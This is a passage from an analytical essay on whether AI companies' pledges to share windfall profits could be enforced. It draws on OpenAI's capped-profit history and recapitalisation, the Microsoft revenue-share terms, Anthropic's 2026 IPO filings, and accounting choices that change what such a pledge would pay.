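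Leike looked for legal battles this lopsided and found none. When the big tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to pay American states $206 billion, the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent millions suing two activists who had about £30,000 to spend over ten years, which is still a ratio below 1,000 to one. The activists lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair, partly because they had no legal aid.

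These ratios probably exaggerate the firm's advantage. A firm's thousandth lawyer adds much less than its tenth, and a distributor with a claim worth $2 trillion should be able to raise money to hire its own lawyers.

O'Keefe replied that much depends on who would be suing the firm. The worst arrangement would give small claims to a huge number of people, who would struggle to act together. He preferred one recipient, or a few named ones, with enough at stake to make suing worthwhile. He still wanted the firm to pay the distributor's legal fees. This would help a distributor that could not otherwise afford to sue, but it would barely deter Cedar, because another $1 billion in fees is trivial compared with a $400 billion saving.

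O'Keefe also suggested borrowing terms that lenders use, such as rules on how the firm keeps its accounts and where it is based, and a duty to compensate the recipient for losses. He thought the best option would be to turn the right to payment into a security that investors could trade. Its buyers would have their own reasons to sue, and its market price would give a judge some evidence of what the lost payments were worth. However, investors might be as sceptical as the judge, and if the distributor sold its claim cheaply, most of the windfall would go to them.

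### How American law differs

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an American court would hold a signatory to its promise even if the distributor gave nothing in return. They rely on the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, which treats a pledge to charity as binding without proof that the charity acted on it. But the *Restatement* is not law, and *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) found that only New Jersey and Iowa seemed to have adopted this rule without qualification. According to Park (2015), a charity in California must either have given something in exchange for the pledge or have relied on it to its detriment.

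Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also look for reliance. In *Danby v. Osteopathic Hospital Ass'n of Delaware* (1954), a hospital association's president had agreed to guarantee its bank loans, first up to $40,000 and then up to $55,000, but tried to withdraw because he disliked how the building was turning out. The court ruled against him because the association had already signed construction contracts. Justice Tunnell wrote that a bare promise to a charity can be revoked at first, but not once the charity has relied on it and cannot pull out "without substantial injury".

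A distributor that has spent twenty years waiting in a small office may have no evidence that it relied on the pledge comparable to a charity's half-built hospital. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up the distributor, or persuading other firms to sign, would be enough to show reliance. They may be right, since Abely shows that judges have often stretched the facts to find that a charity relied on a pledge. Even so, the *Restatement* lets judges limit the remedy "as justice requires", so a distributor that gave nothing in return could win its case but recover only part of what the firm had promised.

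Delaware law looks more promising on the size of damages. In 2006 SIGA, a drug company short of cash, agreed to negotiate in good faith to license an unproven smallpox drug to PharmAthene on terms they had already outlined. The drug's prospects then improved, and SIGA proposed an upfront fee of $40 million to $45 million, although the outline had set a total licence fee of $6 million. The courts eventually awarded PharmAthene $113 million for lost profits. Justice Seitz (2015), in *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc*, explained that a claimant must prove with reasonable certainty that it suffered a loss, but may estimate the amount. A company that breaks an agreement cannot avoid damages because of uncertainty that it created.

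Before the breach, SIGA had privately valued the drug at between $3 billion and $5.6 billion. Cedar's internal estimate of 80% would be similarly damaging if the distributor could obtain it. But a judge who still put the chance of a windfall at 1% might decide that the distributor had not proved any loss. Other American courts might also be less generous than Delaware's. Morris James' *Supreme Court Upholds Expectation Damages Award For Breach of A Preliminary Agreement* notes the dissenting judge's point that some jurisdictions would have given PharmAthene only reliance damages. These repay what the claimant spent, which for a distributor might be little more than its office costs.

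The trial court first gave PharmAthene half of SIGA's net profits for ten years after the first sale of the drug, as JD Supra reports. It replaced the profit share with a lump sum after Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that PharmAthene could claim expectation damages. A distributor would do better with a profit share, because nobody would have to predict the profits.

Innocent buyers are about as safe in Delaware as in England. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a case in which directors had misled their shareholders about a merger, but the court refused to undo the merger because the buyer was innocent. They use the case to argue that shareholders could not stop payments to an innocent distributor. The same reasoning would let Rowan keep Cedar's technology.

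In both countries, normally only the distributor can sue, unless the contract extends that right to others. A distributor that depends on Cedar's goodwill may choose not to sue, and outsiders would find it hard to make it do so. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that usually only a state attorney general can sue an American charity's managers for misusing its funds, and that attorneys general have little incentive to do so. They suggest adopting the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that the charity's charter give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor its managers and sue them if they fail to advance its purposes. Such an outsider might push a reluctant distributor into suing Cedar, but someone would have to pay for the monitoring through all the years before a windfall.

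## OpenAI's cap on investor returns and its removal in 2025

Under a profit-sharing pledge in force from March 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, and a nonprofit had a right to everything above the cap. The nonprofit, which also controlled the company that would have owed it the money, then gave up that right in exchange for ordinary shares. This was not evasion, since OpenAI announced the exchange publicly and two state attorneys general reviewed it. But nearly the same people directed both the company and the nonprofit.

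### A limit of 100 times the investment

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit lab to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computers and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a partnership, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

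Suppose Hazel, an invented fund, put $1 billion into that round and had a right to 10% of every payout. Its returns would be capped at $100 billion, which it would reach once the company had paid out $1 trillion. If payouts came to $1.5 trillion, Hazel's uncapped share would be $150 billion, but it would keep only $100 billion and the nonprofit would get the remaining $50 billion. A cap of five times the investment would have limited Hazel to $5 billion and sent the nonprofit $145 billion.

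A cap of 100 times the investment is very high. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an investment research note, describes how the earliest investors and employees were to be paid first, then Microsoft, with the nonprofit receiving the surplus only after the caps were reached.

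### Profits that stay in the company

The cap counted only money that investors received. Suppose the company earns $100 billion a year and spends all of it on data centres. A fund that invested in the company may hold a stake worth a fortune on paper, but it has received nothing, so it is no closer to its limit. The fund could still raise cash by selling its stake to another fund, but the nonprofit would get nothing. The company could continue like this for decades without breaking its promise.

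OpenAI always expected returns to take a long time. In 2019 it wrote that it hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts, which was a good safeguard against investors who might want to influence the timing. But those members also had a mission to build safe AGI, which is expensive, so they might well have preferred to spend the money on a new data centre, even if some of a payout would have gone to their own nonprofit.

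### How the cap moved

Outsiders could not calculate when returns would start going to the nonprofit because they did not know each investor's cap. The multiple of 100 applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected the multiples to fall as the company made progress. It declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's July 2019 investment, Fortune (2019) reported.

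The caps seem to have moved in the public's favour at first. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that gathers the public evidence, cites Sam Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. But in 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared.

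If the increase applied to Hazel, its $100 billion limit would grow to $249 billion after five years, $619 billion after ten and $3.8 trillion after twenty. Some increase is reasonable to make up for investors' wait, but $619 billion in ten years, discounted at 10% a year, is worth about $239 billion today, more than twice the original limit.

The 20% annual increase in the cap would also let Hazel wait for payouts while the company reinvests, whereas Hazel loses by waiting under a fixed cap. The nonprofit would then wait longer for its turn to be paid, unless payouts grew as fast as the cap.

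These changes did not clearly break OpenAI's promise, because the company had warned in its 2019 announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

### Ordinary shares in place of the cap

By 2025 OpenAI was under pressure to become a more conventional company. Failing to do so by the end of the year would have put a $20 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank at risk, according to Sherwood News. On 28 October OpenAI completed what it called a recapitalisation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission alongside its duties to shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

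OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out who owned what when the deal closed:

| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% |

All of them now hold the same kind of stock, with no limit on what it can earn.

Owning shares lets the foundation benefit from profits that OpenAI never pays out. If OpenAI reinvests those profits well, the share price should rise, and the foundation can sell some shares without waiting for a payout. It gains from the first dollar of growth because its stake has no threshold to meet. In return, it gave up a claim that would have entitled it to a larger percentage of payouts as they grew. Its stake stays at 26% however rich OpenAI becomes, unless the company issues new shares to others, which reduces that percentage.

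The stake has since risen in value. In its tax filing, the foundation valued it at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, plus $26.8 billion for rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, estimated that the stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

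### A price and a date

The rights to further shares are presumably a warrant that the foundation received in the same deal. A warrant lets its holder buy shares later at a set price. The foundation's warrant becomes valuable if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the foundation gets.

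Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI had not said how many shares the warrant covers, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the share price starts at $100 and the foundation may buy 100 million shares at $1,000 each. If the price at expiry is $1,100, the warrant is worth 100 million × $100, or $10 billion. At $2,000 it is worth $100 billion, and at $999 it is worth nothing.

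There is no jump at $1,000, so the other shareholders would gain little by keeping the price just below it. The fixed date is a bigger weakness. If the price reached $1,500 in the fourteenth year and fell to $900 by the end of the fifteenth, the foundation would get no extra shares. Managers could influence the price at expiry by choosing whether to announce an expensive building programme shortly before or after that date. A contract can reduce this problem by using an average price over a year or more, but OpenAI's description mentions only the price at expiration.

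A share price also differs from the value of a company. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion at the time of the deal, so a tenfold rise in its share price would make it worth $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same, or $10 trillion if it doubled the number by selling new ones. Large dividends and spin-offs would also hold the price down, because they take value out of the company. Warrants often contain terms that adjust for such events, and for a takeover before the expiry date, but OpenAI's public description does not mention any such terms.

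A private company's share price is whatever investors agreed to pay in the latest deal. A stock market listing would give the warrant a price anyone could check. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

### What the nonprofit gave up

Critics think the nonprofit made a terrible bargain. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts its loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion. He quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps totaled about $272 billion. Investors would have collected that much first, and the nonprofit would have received the rest.

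If OpenAI eventually pays out a total of V billion dollars, the nonprofit would have received roughly V − 272 billion dollars under the old terms, and would receive roughly 0.26 × V billion under the new ones. The two amounts are equal when V is about 368. The table also shows the result if the caps had first grown by 20% a year for ten years, to a total of $1.68 trillion.

| Total paid out | Old terms, fixed caps | Old terms, caps after ten years of growth | 26% of the shares |
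|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | nothing | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | nothing | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $3.32 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The comparison leaves out the warrant and any shares that OpenAI issues later. Levine's estimate was also a year old by the time of the deal, and Mowshowitz thinks it was too low even when Levine made it. Higher caps would make the old claim worth less.

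The exchange therefore looks good for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but bad if its success is spectacular. Mowshowitz argues that the spectacular outcomes matter most, because most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. OpenAI used to say much the same. Co-founder Greg Brockman said that if it succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would be returned to the world.

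The critics have the better argument on this point. The cap existed to share an enormous windfall, and its removal costs the nonprofit most if such a windfall occurs. But if the press reports about the 20% increase were right, an earlier and much less publicized change had already taken away a large part of what the nonprofit was owed.

The need to raise money explains only part of the exchange. New investors might have refused to buy capped stakes, but Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI could have offered them ordinary shares and kept the caps on existing investors. He doubts that investors who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would have asked for their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for the restructuring, and Microsoft was one of the investors with capped returns.

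### Money now or money later

OpenAI defends removing the cap largely on the grounds that the nonprofit will get money sooner. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote as chair of the board that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Under the cap, the nonprofit might have waited decades to receive any money, and much of the work it wants to fund would be more useful before AGI than after. Even Not For Private Gain counts earlier spending as a benefit of the change.

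The OpenAI Foundation has spent slowly so far. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which Not For Private Gain points out is less than 1% of its assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not classed as a private foundation, but at that rate it would spend about $10 billion a year.

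The foundation's slow start has ordinary causes. It hired its first full-time staff only in March, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of its wealth is on paper rather than in cash it can give away. To spend $25 billion, it will probably have to sell shares, which would reduce its stake in any later windfall.

### What the attorneys general could require

A nonprofit cannot give away its assets as freely as a private investor can. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent a year reviewing the recapitalization and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises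 charitable assets held in his state.

Both officials could have gone to court to oppose the deal, and they used this leverage. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but after pressure from both offices it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Under the final terms, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.

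The attorneys general won much less on financial terms. Jennings said fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of her three aims, but neither office restored the cap or published an estimate of what it had been worth. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) accepts OpenAI's statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Bonta agreed not to object, provided that OpenAI had disclosed every material fact.

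Putting control first was defensible, because a foundation that controls the company can protect its own money if its directors want to. When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of nonprofits that follows the company, asked whether the foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI says that independent financial advisers guided the foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously.

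OpenAI promised the attorneys general that within a year, a second director would serve only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, that OpenAI had not named that director.

The overlap matters for the warrant because the foundation could agree to weaker terms at any time in the next 14 years. California requires 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's control, its mission, the special shares that let the foundation appoint directors, or the location of either headquarters. This requirement does not cover changes to the warrant. The attorneys general might still challenge such a change under general charity law, but only if they learned of it.

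### A lawsuit that came too late

Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, asked a federal court in California to undo the restructuring. He also wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission and profiting from it, which they denied.

In May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports the jury's finding that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) explains that the jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust. Musk's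 lawyer told the Daily Journal that he would appeal.

The ruling therefore leaves open whether the 2025 exchange was lawful or fair. But it shows why a pledge that changes in small steps is hard to enforce. The time limit for suing may start at an early step, when the loss still looks small, and run out before anyone can tell how large the loss will be.

### Microsoft and the $100 billion threshold

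Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and received about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would lose access to the technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits.

A definition like this needs the same details as a pledge, such as which measure of profit counts and over how many years. Somebody also has to judge how much a system could earn before it has earned it. A firm that owes money above a profit threshold wants its profit to look small, but OpenAI had reason to make its prospects look large, because meeting the definition would free it from some of Microsoft's rights.

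In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that their revenue share would continue until the panel had done so. OpenAI could therefore no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, although Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use.

The revenue share no longer depends on AGI. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in April 2026, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20%. The limit is $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). At 20%, OpenAI would reach the limit after $190 billion in qualifying revenue.

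These terms are far easier to check than the old ones because nobody has to define profit or AGI. They also cost OpenAI much less. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimated saving of $97 billion through 2030, which suggests that Microsoft would otherwise have received about $135 billion.

In return for giving up a lot of expected revenue, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and an early arrival of AGI can no longer end OpenAI's payments to it. Microsoft also owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, so it benefits from part of whatever OpenAI saves. In the October deal, it had already secured a licence through 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft had its own board and could have refused either deal. The nonprofit could also have refused, but seven of its eight directors were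 about to serve on the board of the company it was negotiating with.

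## Anthropic's accounts for early 2026: four measures of the same six months

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell stock to the public and had to publish its accounts, which show how much the definition of profit can matter at a real AI firm. Anthropic has not promised anyone a share of its profits, and the fund it has announced will hold shares.

Anthropic's revenue from January to June 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The table shows what a flat 10% pledge with no threshold would have paid on each of the main figures for those six months.

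| Base | January to June 2026 | Payment under a 10% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $1.63 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $3.9 billion | $390 million |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.6 billion | $160 million |
| Operating profit | loss of $693 million | nothing |
| Net profit | loss of $80.7 billion | nothing |

Observers disagree about whether these accounts show a profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable because its operations brought in cash. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, reported that profit "is still elusive". If Anthropic had pledged a tenth of its "profits", its lawyers could have quoted the Associated Press against beneficiaries who quoted Mowshowitz.

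### The $72.4 billion charge

The net loss exceeds the operating loss by about $80 billion, and $72.4 billion of that comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a firm borrows $1 billion, and the lender may take 100 million shares instead of repayment. When a share is worth $10, the lender's claim is worth $1 billion. If the share price rises to $70, the claim is worth $7 billion. The firm then records a debt of $7 billion and a loss of $6 billion, although it has not paid anybody. The cost falls on the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

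Anthropic's notes work in much the same way. The newsletter article *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon holds all of them and that they convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. The notes became far more valuable as investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The other $7.7 billion of the gap also arose below the operating line, where companies record items such as interest and tax.

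Payments under a pledge based on net profit would therefore move in the wrong direction, shrinking when the share price rose. Anthropic reported an enormous loss because investors thought it was doing well. If its shares had instead fallen by $20 while the notes were outstanding, it would have recorded a gain of about $37 billion, and a 10% pledge could have required it to pay up to $3.7 billion in a bad year.

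The size of the charge also depends on judgement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on 30 September 2026, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. Some difference is normal because the borrower's valuation takes account of its own creditworthiness, but Cape Fear Advisors could not explain a gap of $15.7 billion. At a firm with a net profit, a disagreement of that size would change a payment of 10% of profit by almost $1.6 billion.

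A stock market listing makes the notes easier to value because anyone can look up the share price. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which made Amazon's claim worth about $152.8 billion. Once Amazon exchanges the notes for shares, changes in the share price will no longer affect Anthropic's profit.

OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, according to figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, attributes the difference to the same kind of revaluation.

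### Pay in shares and gifts to charity

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit is about $2.3 billion higher than its operating result because it leaves out the costs of share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions.

Neither cost takes cash out of the firm, which is the usual argument for leaving them out. But staff accept shares in place of salary, and if Anthropic stopped issuing shares it would have to pay them more in cash. A pledge based on adjusted profit would exclude that cost. This would favour the public at first, because it makes the base larger, but the firm could then lower its payment by replacing shares with cash, even if its total staff costs did not change.

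Anthropic matches its employees' charitable donations, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for this programme in the third quarter alone. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* described an earlier set of figures as a glimpse of both the large sums about to reach nonprofits and the cost to shareholders.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. Without the $2.0 billion in matching charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, and a 10% pledge would have paid the public about $143 million. The firm's gifts to charity would therefore have eliminated that payment. A firm could fairly reply that $2.0 billion is fourteen times $143 million, and that charging it for both would punish generosity. The beneficiaries might reply that employees chose where the $2.0 billion went. A pledge can specify whether such gifts are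 deducted from profit, but only if its drafter anticipates the question.

### Cash that arrives before the revenue

Operating cash flow was $2.3 billion higher than adjusted profit. Besides depreciation, gaps like this usually arise because customers pay early or the company has not yet paid its suppliers.

A business can pay $240 in advance for a year's seat on one of Claude's team plans. If it pays on 1 June, Anthropic has received $240 by the end of the month but has earned only $20 of revenue. It earns the remaining $220 over the next eleven months.

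Cash flow is harder to dispute than profit because an auditor can check it against bank statements, but it is still easy to shift between periods. A firm that owes a supplier $500 million could pay on 1 July instead of 30 June, which would raise its cash flow for the first half of the year by $500 million. Under a pledge based on cash flow, it would pay its bills early to reduce the amount it had to share.

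Operating cash flow also excludes spending on buildings and equipment. Anthropic's remained positive, reaching $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, while the firm had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the same period.

### What the rules require and what managers choose

Accounting rules explain most of the gap between the net loss and the operating loss. A company that carries notes at their current value has to report changes in that value. American rules often let a company choose this treatment when it first issues the notes, but it cannot reverse the choice later.

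Accounting rules also require Anthropic to deduct share-based pay and donations when calculating operating profit. Management chooses to leave them out of the adjusted figure, although the SEC requires companies to show how such a figure relates to the official one. Adjusted profit differs from cash flow partly because of rules about when a sale counts as revenue and partly because of routine decisions about when to send and pay bills.

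Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose any of these figures to escape a profit pledge. It had no such pledge, and a company about to sell shares has reason to look more profitable. A firm that owed a share of its profits would be tempted to look less profitable, and could use many of the same accounting choices to do so.

An auditor would limit those choices but might not explain them right away. Anthropic's interim accounts for 2026 are unaudited. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the auditor of a newly listed company like Anthropic does not have to name the items it found hardest to check until it reports on the company's first annual accounts after listing. Beneficiaries who relied on the October filing would not have had that list.

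### One profitable quarter

On 2 November, Anthropic amended its filing to add results for July to September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) contain enough figures to calculate each quarter's result.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
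|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | –$1.67 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$0.97 billion | +$2.2 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | –$0.57 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| All nine months | $33.2 billion | –$1.26 billion | +$4.1 billion |

The second quarter was the only one of the past seven in which Anthropic made an operating profit, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A pledge of 10% of operating profit would have paid $97 million if calculated quarter by quarter, and nothing if calculated over all nine months. The same pledge applied to adjusted profit would have paid about $470 million by quarter and about $410 million over the nine months, because the first-quarter loss would have reduced the total.

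Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss on the donation charges and on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. The computing bill was an expense of running and expanding the business, and no change of accounting method would remove it.

The adjusted figures also give a rough estimate of how much staff received in shares. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% implies a profit of about $2.5 billion, which is $3.1 billion more than the operating result. The donation charges account for $2.0 billion of that difference, which leaves about $1.1 billion for share-based pay.

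### How much of a sale counts as revenue

A pledge based on revenue would avoid the arguments about notes, shares and donations, but firms can still disagree about how much revenue a sale produces.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through one of them, and the cloud company keeps $15. Under gross recording, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a $15 expense. Under net recording, it reports $85 of revenue and no such expense. Its profit is the same, but if it had pledged 10% of revenue, it would owe $10 under the first method and $8.50 under the second.

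Anthropic uses the gross method and records the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI uses the net method for some of its sales through partners such as Microsoft. American accounting rules allow both methods, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

The choice depends on which company is the "principal", meaning the one that controls the service and is responsible for providing it to the customer. The other company is an agent that takes a commission. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the arguments they make to the SEC.

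A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net recording would reduce its revenue by 6% to 10%. For the first half of 2026, that would have lowered a payment of 10% of revenue by about $100 million to $160 million. If nearly half of all sales go through the cloud companies, the reduction implies that those companies keep between about an eighth and a fifth of each sale they handle.

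A firm's accounting method has to fit its contracts, so it could not switch methods each year to suit a pledge. But it could negotiate new contracts that made the cloud company the principal. That would shrink the base of the pledge, and customers would notice little difference.

The distinction caused confusion about OpenAI's revenue in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the figure at $50 billion. The higher figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic reports its own revenue. OpenAI had told investors that its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*.

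Going from $70 billion to $50 billion is a 29% reduction, far more than the 6% to 10% estimated for Anthropic. OpenAI's partners presumably handle a larger share of its sales than Anthropic's partners do, or keep a larger share of each sale.

Neither number is revenue OpenAI earned in a year. Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so $50 billion corresponds to sales of about $4.2 billion in September. Cape Fear Advisors puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion. A 10% pledge would have paid $1.3 billion for that year if it were based on revenue, and nothing if it were based on operating profit.

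### How long a chip lasts

Anthropic has so far relied heavily on rented computing power, and rent counts as a cost immediately. It is now building its own infrastructure. The more equipment a firm owns, the more its profit depends on the working life it assumes for that equipment, as with Alder's servers.

Nobody knows for certain how long a chip will stay useful. It may run for six years but become uneconomic after three, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In the same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Both changes appear in the companies' annual reports for 2024, and both may have been reasonable, since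 companies use their servers differently.

Suppose Birch, an invented AI firm, buys $60 billion of chips and earns $25 billion a year from them, before depreciation, for six years. If it assumes the chips will last six years, it deducts $10 billion a year. If it assumes they will last three, it deducts $20 billion a year for three years and nothing after that.

| Assumed life | Annual profit, years 1–3 | Annual profit, years 4–6 | Total paid at 10% of all profit | Total paid at 10% of profit above $20 billion a year |
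|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $15 billion | $15 billion | $9 billion | nothing |
| Three years | $5 billion | $25 billion | $9 billion | $1.5 billion |

Under the flat pledge, Birch pays $9 billion either way, but the shorter life postpones most of it. If Birch pays at the end of each year and discounts at 10%, the shorter life reduces the cost of its promise from $6.5 billion to $5.9 billion in today's money.

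The threshold reverses Birch's incentive. With a six-year life, its profit never reaches $20 billion, so the public gets nothing, whereas a three-year life pushes profit over the threshold in the last three years. A rule against unusually short lives would therefore protect a flat pledge but could reduce what the public gets from a pledge with a threshold.

A real firm buys new chips every year, which blurs this pattern. But as long as its purchases keep growing quickly, it has more new chips than old ones, so a short assumed life can hold down its profit.

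### When development costs count

Training a model costs a great deal before the model earns anything. A firm can deduct that cost from profit at once, or treat the model as an asset and spread the cost over the years it brings in revenue.

Suppose a laboratory spent $1 billion last year on a model that earns $3 billion this year, while it spends $5 billion training the next one. If it deducts training costs as it incurs them, it reports a loss of $2 billion. If it waits to deduct each model's cost until that model is on sale, and expects each model to sell for one year, it deducts only last year's $1 billion and reports a profit of $2 billion. Under a pledge to share 10% of profits, it would owe nothing in the first case and $200 million in the second.

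Firms cannot choose freely between the two. American rules generally require them to deduct research costs at once but spread some of the cost of developing software for their own use. International rules require a firm to spread development costs once it can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible and likely to pay for itself. Managers have to judge when research ends and development begins, which is difficult when nobody knows how well a model will work until its training ends. They also have to estimate how long the model will sell. If a rival releases something better after four months, the firm may have to write off the remaining cost immediately, eliminating the profit on which it would have owed a payment.

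## Moving profit across borders: commodity booms and Facebook's Irish subsidiary

Accounting choices affect how much profit a firm reports and when. A multinational can also influence which country its profit appears in through transfer prices, the prices its companies charge each other. Suppose an AI firm called Maple has an American parent that earns $10 billion a year before paying an Irish subsidiary to license the group's model. Raising the annual fee from $2 billion to $6 billion would move $4 billion of profit from America to Ireland.

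As with Alder's software transfer, this hurts the beneficiaries only if the pledge covers a single company. A pledge of 10% of the parent's own profit would pay $400 million instead of $800 million, while 10% of the group's consolidated profit before tax would be $1 billion at either price. A pledge based on consolidated profit after tax would pay slightly more with the higher fee, which would raise that profit from $8.02 billion to $8.26 billion if tax were 21% in America and 15% in Ireland.

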